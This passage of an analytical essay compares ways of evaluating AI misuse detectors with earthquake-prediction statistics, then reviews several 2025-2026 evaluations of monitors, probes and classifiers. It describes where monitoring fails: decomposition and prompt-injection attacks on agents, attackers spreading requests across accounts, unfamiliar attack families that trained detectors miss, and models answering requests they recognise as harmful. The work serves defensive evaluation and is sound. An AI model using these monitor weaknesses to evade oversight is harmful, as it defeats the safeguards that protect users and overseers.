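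Kagan also removed the clusters from the catalogue. When his procedure deleted only one aftershock, the probability that VAN's remaining successes were luck was 3.3%. When he used a wider definition, the procedure deleted one foreshock and three aftershocks, and the probability rose to 35%. Whether VAN passed therefore depended on the definition of an aftershock. He concluded that any real link between the signals and earthquakes must be weak, though he did not rule one out.

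Stark compared VAN with the semi-automatic alarm in 1996 and 1997. The wider dispute remained unsettled, and according to Luen and Stark the participants couldn't even agree on how many predictions had succeeded. Park (1996) reports in *Precursors to Earthquakes* that some but not all statistical analyses found VAN better than random sampling of the catalogue. *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method* objects that nobody had yet stated the method as a testable hypothesis, since the telegrams announcing the predictions didn't fully specify the earthquakes.

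### An automatic alarm for the 20 accounts

Luen and Stark wrote only about earthquakes, so applying their argument to misuse is an extrapolation. The figures below come from the hypothetical service with 20 harmful accounts, each of which sends 500 requests a day, 50 of them harmful.

Suppose a reviewer confirms each account's first harmful request immediately, and the operator then flags everything else the account sends that day. The rule misses only the first of each account's 50 harmful requests, so its hit rate is 98%. If the harmful requests come at random points in the day, the rule flags about 490 of each account's 500 requests, or 0.098% of all traffic. Its gain is 1,000. The detector in the running example caught 90% of harmful requests while flagging 0.109% of traffic, so this rule catches more and flags less, without reading any of the requests it flags.

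If an evaluator kept these flags fixed and assigned the 1,000 harmful labels at random across the day's traffic, the expected number of hits would be about one. The rule gets 980, so it passes this test even more easily than the corresponding earthquake rule did.

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to find the first harmful request. If reviewers only ever confirm half of the accounts, the other ten get everything they ask for, and the rule catches 49% of the harm while flagging half as much traffic. Its gain is still 1,000 because harmful requests still make up a tenth of the flagged traffic, so gain alone doesn't reflect the missed harm.

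Delay has a similar effect. If an account's requests are spread evenly over 24 hours and confirmation takes six hours, another 12 or 13 harmful requests get through, and the hit rate falls to about 73%, again at the same gain. If the account sends all its harmful requests within ten minutes, a one-hour delay reduces the hit rate to zero.

The rule also has to start afresh with each new account. With the same 1,000 harmful requests, immediate confirmation and 500 requests per account, it would perform as follows:

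| Harmful accounts | Harmful requests from each | Hit rate | Flagged share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 98% | 0.098% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 80% | 0.83% | 96 |
| 500 | 2 | 50% | 1.7% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 2.5% | 0 |

The automatic alarm is therefore hard to beat only when harm is concentrated in a few accounts. An evaluator should calculate this baseline for the accounts in the test data, with a realistic delay, and start it from requests that the operator would have confirmed.

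### Flagging by past base rate

A simpler baseline, which seismologists call relative intensity, uses only long-run frequencies. It keeps an alarm on permanently in the most active regions, as described earlier. Unlike an automatic alarm, it doesn't react to new events during the test.

Relative intensity (RI) can be hard to beat. In the chart from *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm*, it did significantly better than NSHM, a reference hazard model, where the miss rate was below 50%.

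For misuse, topics can take the place of regions. If biology makes up 1% of requests and 60% of harmful ones, a rule that flags every biology request has a gain of 60. The operator could also flag all of today's traffic from the accounts with the most confirmed misuse last month.

Flagging whole topics may far exceed the inspection budget. Luen and Stark describe a solution from a study of official Chinese earthquake predictions between 1990 and 1998, in which Shi, Liu and Zhang divided the country into 3,743 cells and generated random predictions for comparison. In some of these, each cell's chance of an alarm was proportional to its past rate of earthquakes, and one version also had exactly as many alarms as the official predictions. An operator can similarly flag requests at random, with higher odds in topics that have produced more misuse, until the flagged share matches the detector's.

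Researchers often omit such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes and found that only 66.9% compared their model with any baseline. Most of those baselines were other machine-learning methods or simple models that treat earthquakes as independent. They also describe a neural network with 13,000 parameters that DeVries and colleagues published to forecast where aftershocks will strike. Mignan and Broccardo later got identical results from a model with two parameters, and found that the network was no more accurate than a simple empirical law.

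### Weighting flagged traffic by expected harm

Instead of drawing a second curve for this baseline, an evaluator can weight the horizontal axis by each topic's base rate, as Molchan does for regions. Let $s_i$ be the share of topic $i$ that the detector flags, and $w_i$ the topic's share of all harm. The weighted flagged share is

$$s_w=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Flagging the same number of requests in each topic at random would also give this hit rate on average, so a detector that uses only the topic falls on the diagonal.

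Suppose a detector flags 10% of biology requests and 0.1% of all others, and catches 80% of the harm in biology and 50% of the rest. Its hit rate is 68%, its ordinary flagged share 0.199% and its weighted flagged share 6.04%. The gain then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{h}{s}=\frac{s_w}{s}\times\frac{h}{s_w}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 342\approx 30.4\times 11.3$$

The detector's gain of 342 is the product of a factor of about 30 from concentrating on biology and a factor of about 11 from picking out harmful requests within each topic. A reader who saw only the total gain would greatly overestimate how well the detector tells harmful biology requests from harmless ones.

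Results in seismology also look much more modest on a weighted axis. The M8 algorithm declares periods of increased danger for very large earthquakes. For 1985 to 2003, Molchan and Keilis-Borok cite two misses among 11 earthquakes of about magnitude 8, with 33% of the weighted space and time under alarm. That is a hit rate of 82%, 49 points above chance. For magnitudes around 7.5, M8 predicted 30 of 52 earthquakes with 34% under alarm, which is only 24 points above chance.

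The weights are hard to know. Molchan calls it illusory to justify weighting by area on the grounds that past earthquake rates are hard to estimate. Without the rates, nobody can tell how far a result lies from what trivial strategies achieve. An operator faces the same problem with topics. If the operator estimates each topic's share of harm from the detector's own past hits, a topic where the detector has never caught anything gets a weight of zero, and the detector's false alarms there no longer count.

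The weighted share is also a poor measure of workload, because a flag in a quiet topic takes as long to review as one in biology. It should supplement the ordinary flagged share, which the operator still needs for planning.

The formula can also use accounts instead of topics. For the 20 accounts, each with 5% of the harm, the automatic alarm has a weighted flagged share of 98% and a hit rate of 98%, so it falls on the diagonal. A detector that read content perfectly would flag only the 50 harmful requests from each account, reaching a hit rate of 100% at a weighted flagged share of 10%.

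### Shuffling flags without breaking up clusters

Significance tests need similar care, because a detector's flags also cluster. Suppose the 20 harmful exchanges in the small test above are four texts, each sent five times by one account. A useless detector that flags 10% of texts at random would then pass the binomial test at the 5% level 34% of the time, because flagging any one of the four texts gives it five hits, which is enough for significance.

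An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the events fixed and moving whole groups of flags. Mulargia, Gasperini and colleagues (2015), in *Purported precursors*, tested earthquake predictions this way after Italy's civil protection department funded nine research groups to look for warning signs. They merged overlapping alarms, then compared the predictions with random sets that had the same number of alarms, with the same places and durations, but at random times. To generate each random set, they shuffled the durations and put random gaps between them.

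Measurements of temperature, water flow and other quantities in wells in Emilia-Romagna contained 129 anomalies, which merging reduced to 73 predictions. Of these, 20 succeeded, but random sets did at least as well in 80% of 10,000 simulations. For another group's radon measurements from a well in north-eastern Italy, Mulargia and colleagues tried 16 combinations of distance and time. In the best one, random sets did at least as well 8% of the time. They did not consider this significant, since one of 16 attempts may easily look good by luck.

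They also ran the radon test backwards, counting earthquakes before each anomaly instead of after it. For some short periods, the anomalies followed earthquakes more closely than almost any random set did, probably because earthquakes crush rock, which releases radon. So the anomalies were probably caused by one earthquake and sometimes happened to precede the next in a cluster.

A similar test for misuse could work on one account at a time. The evaluator arranges the account's requests in a circle, in the order they arrived, and rotates the flags by a random number of places. This preserves the number of flags and their runs, but breaks the link between flags and the content of requests. If the real pattern catches more harmful requests than nearly all the rotated ones, the detector can pick out harmful requests within an account. The automatic alarm fails this test because it flags 98%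 of each account's requests and would catch about 49 of the 50 harmful ones after any rotation.

Swapping complete patterns of flags between accounts of similar size instead tests whether the detector picks the right accounts. The automatic alarm passes this test easily. Rotation is uninformative for an account whose requests are nearly all harmful, as in a distillation campaign, because every rotation gives almost the same number of hits. Swapping still works for such accounts, as long as the evaluator treats accounts from the same campaign as one.

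### Usefulness and skill at reading content

An operator might reply that a detector should be free to exploit clustering if most of what an account sends after one confirmed attack deserves a second look. This is right when the goal is to stop harm. An operator with that goal should use account history and judge the whole system by how much harm it catches and how much traffic it flags.

But the result for the whole system doesn't show how well the detector recognises harmful content. Suppose that once the detector's first hit in an account is immediately confirmed, the system automatically flags every request from that account, starting with the hit. If misses are independent, the system's hit rate for the 20 accounts is 82% with a detector that recognises only 10% of harmful requests, and 99.8% with one that recognises 90%. If either detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both systems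 flag about 0.2% of traffic.

The difference between the detectors matters far more if attackers spread their requests across many accounts. If 500 accounts each send two harmful requests, the combined system would catch 14.5% of the harm with the weaker detector and 94.5% with the better one. People who lose accounts have a reason to open more, so an operator who relies on harmful requests being clustered in a few accounts should expect that clustering to decrease.

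Clustering may also help least with the most serious events. One of the Italian groups used a neural network to forecast the next day's earthquakes from earlier ones in the same area. According to Mulargia and colleagues, it predicted 73% of those of magnitude 2 or more, but none of the 25 of magnitude 4 or more. Similarly, if a careful attacker makes only one request for help with a pathogen, there is no earlier request to trigger an automatic alarm.

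To measure how well a detector reads content, an evaluator can report its hit rate on each account's first harmful request. The automatic alarm scores zero on this measure because it is triggered only by that request. The margin of error is wide, since the measure uses only 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the example. But an operator who already flags known offenders needs a detector mainly for those 20.

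## What published evaluations of AI misuse detectors show

Apart from Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers, five evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give useful evidence on how well detectors work. Four test detectors for AI misuse. The fifth tests detectors for attacks on websites, where harm is also rare and a slower model or a person can check only a small share of requests. The evaluations count different units, use different judgements as ground truth and allow very different numbers of false alarms, so a higher figure in one often doesn't mean a better detector.

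### Can a model judge its own conversations?

Since June 2026, Claude has assessed the safety of many of its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Anthropic's system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, names the kind of harm, assigns a priority for human review, notes whether it refused, and explains its judgement in one sentence. This takes little computing time because Claude reuses the intermediate results from processing the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few words.

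According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the flagging system runs on a large part of Claude's traffic, and users don't see its assessments. Staff can investigate flagged conversations later, but other safeguards, not the flags, do the blocking.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with written instructions for judging conversations. Its flags serve as the reference labels, so the 78% measures agreement with the classifier, not the share of harmful conversations caught. For example, if the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and raises no false alarms, self-assessment catches between 62% and 82% of them, depending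 on how many it catches that the classifier misses.

The false-positive rate has the same weakness. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that it helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If the stronger classifier also missed some of this misuse, the test would count correct flags on it as false positives.

Random flagging also finds most large campaigns, so finding them isn't strong evidence of accuracy on its own. But Claude's explanations and harm categories, which staff can search for similar cases, may make it much easier to recognise the harm in a flagged conversation.

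In a service with 10 million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 100,000 false alarms. Reading them all at $5 each would cost $500,000 a day. A rate this high would be hard to justify in a system that blocks conversations. The newest weapons classifiers refused only 0.05% of queries. A 1% rate makes more sense for passive monitoring, where staff can read the highest-priority conversations first. They will probably read far less than 1% of conversations, so the hit rate at that smaller share matters more than the 78%.

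The separate figure for high-priority cases is useful because a single hit rate ignores severity. It also implies a lower hit rate for the remaining cases. Self-assessment flagged 76% of the remaining cases if a tenth of the reference cases were high priority, and 62% if half were.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which introduced the BELLS benchmark, found that models often answer requests that they recognise as harmful when asked separately. The paper puts this share at up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and above 50% for Mistral Large, and suggests having models supervise themselves as an interim solution. Asking a model whether a request was harmful after it has answered can catch such cases, but may miss conversations in which the user has misled the model about what is going on. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic acknowledges misses, especially when people deliberately try to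 get around its safeguards.

### General models against commercial detectors

BELLS compares how five specialised products classify single prompts with how general models do when simply asked whether a prompt is harmful. The test set has 990 plainly worded prompts, ranging from benign through borderline to harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. GPT-4 first sorted the plain prompts, then two AI safety experts reviewed the borderline and harmful ones and had to agree on each. GPT-4 also performed best as a detector. The researchers kept a separate evaluation set for it, but it may still have benefited from helping to decide what counts as harmful.

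Two column headings in the paper's main results seem to be the wrong way round. The figures under "adversarial detection rate" closely match the averages of the detection rates that the paper gives for direct requests in 11 categories of harm. For the product Lakera Guard, both are 66.5%. With the headings exchanged, which also fits the paper's own description of the products, some of the results are:

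| Detector | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Product | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
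| Prompt Guard | Product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The benchmark tests each detector at only one setting, so one is clearly better than another only if it catches more misuse and raises fewer false alarms. GPT-4 beats NeMo, Lakera Guard and LangKit on both counts. (NeMo is also a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt.) The comparison with LLM Guard is less clear, because LLM Guard raised almost no false alarms and still caught most jailbreaks. An operator who can flag only a very small share of traffic might find it useful for jailbreaks, although it misses almost every harmful request in plain language. The benchmark's combined score of 0.700 for LLM Guard does not show this difference between jailbreaks and plain requests.

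GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% would still produce 150,000 false alarms a day in the running example. BELLS doesn't show how many harmful prompts GPT-4 would catch at 0.1%, because GPT-4 answers only yes or no, so the operator has no threshold to raise.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* gives a range for each figure, and some are very wide, such as 18.9% plus or minus 14.4 points for NeMo's false-positive rate. All six general models caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the percentages in the breakdown by category imply only about 30 prompts per category. With 30 hits in 30 cases, the Wilson interval for the detection rate starts at 89%. The models are also several generations old, so the ranking is better evidence of how general models compared with specialised products in 2025 than of what an operator should use today.

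### Choosing the threshold by weighted error

One detector can look better than another only because its threshold was set differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, avoids this by setting every threshold to the value that gives the smallest weighted error on a validation set separate from the training and test data. The paper tests probes that read the internal state of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks.

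The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on difficult harmless prompts, such as questions about defending a network. With $f_o$ for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and $f_d$ for the rate on difficult harmless prompts, the weighted error is proportional to

$$50f_o+5(1-h)+2f_d$$

In the running example, this rule counts one miss as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though it gives the false-alarm rate $f_o$ ten times the weight of the miss rate. One percentage point of $f_o$ is about 100,000 harmless exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is ten harmful ones. The rule allows an extra point of $f_o$ if it raises the hit rate by at least ten points, which means about 100,000 more false alarms to catch 100 more harmful exchanges.

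That ratio depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 1% were harmful, the same weights would make a miss only about ten times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who copies the weights without considering the prevalence may therefore treat misses as more or less serious than anyone intended.

A weighted error also leads to different workloads for different detectors. Leaving out the difficult harmless prompts, the rule would set detectors A and B from the earlier examples as follows:

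| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Flags a day | About 118,000 | About 40,000 |
| Hit rate | 77% | 85% |

An operator who can handle 50,000 flags a day could use B at this setting but not A. With a fixed flag budget, both detectors would produce the same number of flags, so the operator could compare their hit rates directly. The weighted error is the better choice if the operator can add capacity when more flags are worth handling.

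Readers can't recover a detector's point on the hit-rate curve from the weighted error alone; they need the separate false-alarm and miss rates. A detector with 1% false alarms on ordinary traffic and 10% misses gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 from the first two terms. One with 0.1% false alarms and 19% misses also gets 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.0, though it raises a tenth as many false alarms and misses almost twice as many attacks.

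Google DeepMind's ordinary prompts include anonymised user traffic, but also tests of model capabilities and synthetic prompts written for other purposes, so the false-positive rate on this mixture may differ from the rate on live traffic. The validation set contains no difficult harmless prompts, so their weight of 2 presumably affects the reported test error but not the threshold. If it did affect the threshold, the rule would accept a 25-point rise in the false-positive rate on these prompts for every ten-point gain in the hit rate, which might frustrate security professionals.

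The researchers also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and Flash decides the rest. One combination did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that it sent Flash only about 2% of prompts. When Flash decided 8% of prompts, the weighted error fell below that of either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. The 8% is the share sent to Flash, not the share flagged, because Flash clears some of those prompts and the probe flags some of the remaining 92% by itself.

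### A generous budget and late flags

AI agents can do harm over dozens of steps, so it matters when a detector flags misuse as well as whether it does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, published by researchers at Oxford in October 2026, tests both. Each of its roughly 6,200 examples is a whole agent run that the language model Gemma 4 wrote or completed. In some runs, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one by one (a decomposition attack). In others, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email (a prompt injection attack).

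The researchers label a harm window in each harmful run, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had not yet done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late. The benchmark therefore splits the hit rate by the time of the first flag:

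$$h=h_{\text{early}}+h_{\text{in time}}+h_{\text{late}}$$

Detectors that judge the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injection. However, all 17 detector configurations did poorly on decomposition attacks when they had to flag the attack within the required time window. This suggests that many of the detections behind the 0.95 came too early or too late.

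A strict window also makes success by chance much less likely, so a low score isn't necessarily close to that of random flagging. Suppose each run has 70 messages and a random flagger flags 10% of runs, whether harmless or harmful. Its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68 in only about 6% of harmful runs. That figure drops to 1.4% with a ten-message window, the median for decomposition attacks, and to 0.3% with a two-message window, the median for prompt injection.

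Whether an early flag should count as a failure depends on what the operator does with it. If the operator stops the agent at message 1, the user loses the entire task. But if the flag only adds the run to a list for closer monitoring, an early one may be the most useful kind.

Detectors that judge the content of requests had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injection, barely better than chance. The benchmark's design probably explains much of this. Its harmless prompt-injection runs contain the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores them and finishes the user's task. A detector that recognises a planted instruction will therefore give high scores to both groups. Such a detector may not overlook the instruction, but the result shows that it can't tell whether the agent obeyed, which an operator needs to know before stopping the agent.

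The benchmark reports hit rates at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would allow up to a million false alarms a day in a service with 10 million daily agent runs. Deployed systems flag far less traffic. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers refuse 0.05% of queries, and Fable 5's safeguards triggered in at most 5% of sessions at launch. Even so, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes Fable 5's safeguards as apparently quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating.

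Part of the gap comes from counting runs instead of messages. If a detector checks 20 messages in each run and false alarms are independent, false alarms in 10% of runs correspond to false alarms on about 0.5% of messages, which is ten times the rate of the weapons classifiers instead of 200 times.

An AUC gives little idea of what would happen at a smaller budget. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as detector A's do, the hit rates would be:

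| AUC | At a 10% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may do better or worse than this. The benchmark is also too small to settle the question, because its main set of decomposition attacks has only 583 harmless runs. By the rule of three, even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could have a false-positive rate of up to 0.5%.

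### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector may also receive harmful requests unlike any in its training data. The Gemini researchers found that older probe designs did badly on long prompts when trained only on short ones. New designs improved performance on long prompts, but the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

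In *Escalate or Close* (November 2026), Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen directly measured the effect of unfamiliar attacks. Their detectors read requests to websites, and a slower model or a person examines only the requests that a detector escalates. The researchers inserted attack strings from seven families into real browsing requests. They left out one family at a time when training the detectors and choosing thresholds, and let every detector escalate 5% of harmless requests.

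The effect was largest for path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files that a website isn't supposed to serve. Three detectors that the researchers had trained on examples escalated these shares of it:

| Detector | Traversal in the training data | Traversal left out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a small model built for yes-or-no decisions | 99.3% | 31.1% |
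| A model that counts short strings of characters | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The requests are the same in both columns, so the drop comes from leaving traversal out of the training data. Without it, the character model did worse than a random flagger, which would have escalated about 5%. If the test had used only attack types from the training data, all three detectors would have looked excellent, with little difference between them.

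The result also depends on randomness in training. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, which excluded traversal attacks, and it escalated between 50% and 81% of these attacks. All ten versions handled familiar attacks well, so the operator couldn't have used those results to pick out the better ones. ModernBERT was also often confidently wrong, giving between 37% and 60% of the traversal attacks, depending on the version, less than a 5% probability of being attacks.

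Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family at the same budget and needed no training on the website's own data. Part of their advantage may come from having seen the attack strings, which are public, during training. To check this, the researchers used attacks on vulnerabilities that became public only after the models' release. Jev escalated all nine available cases, but with so few cases its true rate could be as low as 66%.

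Jev and Clef look equally good at a budget of 5%, but at 0.1% Jev escalated 82% to 97% of each family and Clef 68% to 91%. One version of ModernBERT was the best of the ten on traversal at 5% but caught only 6% of it at 0.1%.

The study also contains a striking result on cascades. To save money, a cheap first stage can rank all requests and forward only the top 20% to Jev. Every cascade escalated roughly 5% of harmless requests overall, but the share of unfamiliar traversal attacks they escalated depended almost entirely on the first stage:

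| First stage | Traversal escalated by the cascade |
|---|---|
| Character model | 19% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| Public rule set | 97% |
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |

Forwarding a random 20% of requests would have sent Jev about 20% of the attacks, so the character model did no better than chance. The cascade still had a gain of nearly four because Jev flagged most of the attacks it received. An evaluator who checked only whether the cascade beat random flagging would have approved a system that missed four in five of these attacks.

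The rule set also misses some attacks. The cascade with the rule set escalated 73% of attacks against 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, while Jev alone escalated 98%. The cascade did worst on requests that bypass a login, escalating 29% of them. These requests often look like ordinary use of the website, and the rule set found nothing suspicious in 80% of them.

Even Jev's 98% needs a correction, because the attacks on recent vulnerabilities came from a scanning tool's templates and look unusual whether or not they contain anything harmful. Kisielewicz and colleagues made harmless copies of 62 of these requests by replacing the attack with a legitimate value, such as a search term. Jev escalated 37% of the copies, although its budget for ordinary requests was 5%. The public rule set caught fewer attacks but escalated only 2% of the copies.

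Detectors trained on older vulnerabilities relied even more on appearance. After this training, ModernBERT escalated 99% of the recent attacks and 89% of the harmless copies. A control model that couldn't read the part of the request containing the attack escalated 93% of the recent attacks and all of the copies. Judged by their hit rates alone, these models would have seemed to have learned to recognise attacks.

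### Which results belong on the same curve?

The results side by side are:

| Study | Unit | Reference labels | False-positive rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Conversation | Flags from a stronger classifier | 1% | 78% caught, 94% of high-priority cases |
| *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* | Prompt | GPT-4 and two experts | 1.5% for GPT-4 | GPT-4 caught 87% |
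| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | Prompt | Sets of known attacks and harmless prompts | Follows from the weighted error | Probe plus Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone |
| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | Agent run | Known attacks, with a labelled harm window | Up to 10% | AUC of 0.95 and 0.99, poor timing on decomposition attacks |
| Kisielewicz and colleagues | Web request | Attacks inserted by the researchers | 5%, 1% and 0.1% | Jev caught at least 97.6% of each family at 5%, and 82% to 97% at 0.1% |

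Any pair of hit rate and false-positive rate gives a point on a hit-rate curve once an evaluator assumes a prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, self-assessment would flag 1.01% of traffic with a gain of 77, while GPT-4 in BELLS would flag 1.51% with a gain of 57. These results can't show which detector is better because they come from different tests. The self-assessment result measures agreement with another classifier on conversations with Fable 5, while the GPT-4 result comes from prompts that researchers collected for a benchmark. The order might reverse if the detectors swapped test sets.

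Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons across studies. The web study allows the best comparisons because it tests every detector on the same requests at the same budgets, and its three budgets are enough to sketch the useful end of each curve. BELLS provides one point per detector, using the same prompts for all of them. The Oxford benchmark supports comparisons among its own 17 configurations, though not at budgets as small as those of deployed systems. A weighted error like the one for the Gemini probes cannot be plotted on the curve until someone splits it into its separate rates.

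Several of these test sets are effectively smaller than their totals because many of their harmful examples are related. The 1,881 harmful prompt injection runs in the Oxford benchmark come from 947 combinations of a user's task and a planted task, and the underlying collection has only 97 user tasks. If results for the same user task had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,881 runs would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent runs. The 5,000 jailbreaks in BELLS are also versions of a much smaller number of plain prompts.

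Kisielewicz and colleagues address this problem for the rate of confident misses. One of their resampling methods gives each group of requests with nearly the same attack string a single weight, much like resampling by campaign. They also found that false alarms cluster by website. Among the 21 sites with at least 50 harmless test requests, Jev escalated none of these requests from 11 sites but 88% from one, where a program kept sending a stray pair of brackets. A detector can therefore stay within a 5% budget across all sites and still flag most of the harmless requests from one of them.

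Their study also has the strongest baselines. One was trained only on normal requests, yet it escalated 46% of traversal attacks at the 5% budget, more than Laya or the character model did after training on other attacks. The public rule set escalated 86%, more than any of the three trained detectors.

A third control exposed a flaw in the public attack collection that the study uses. Every attack in the original collection arrived in the same kind of request, so a model could separate attacks from normal traffic perfectly without reading the attacks. After the researchers moved the attacks into real requests, the same model did no better than chance.

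An alarm that automatically flags the later conversations of known offenders would be a harder baseline for detectors of AI misuse to beat. It can't be calculated for BELLS or the Oxford benchmark, because their prompts didn't come from real accounts. Anthropic could calculate it for self-assessment, whose conversations belong to accounts. If the alarm also caught most of the stronger classifier's cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, the 78% would be little evidence of how well Claude recognises harm.
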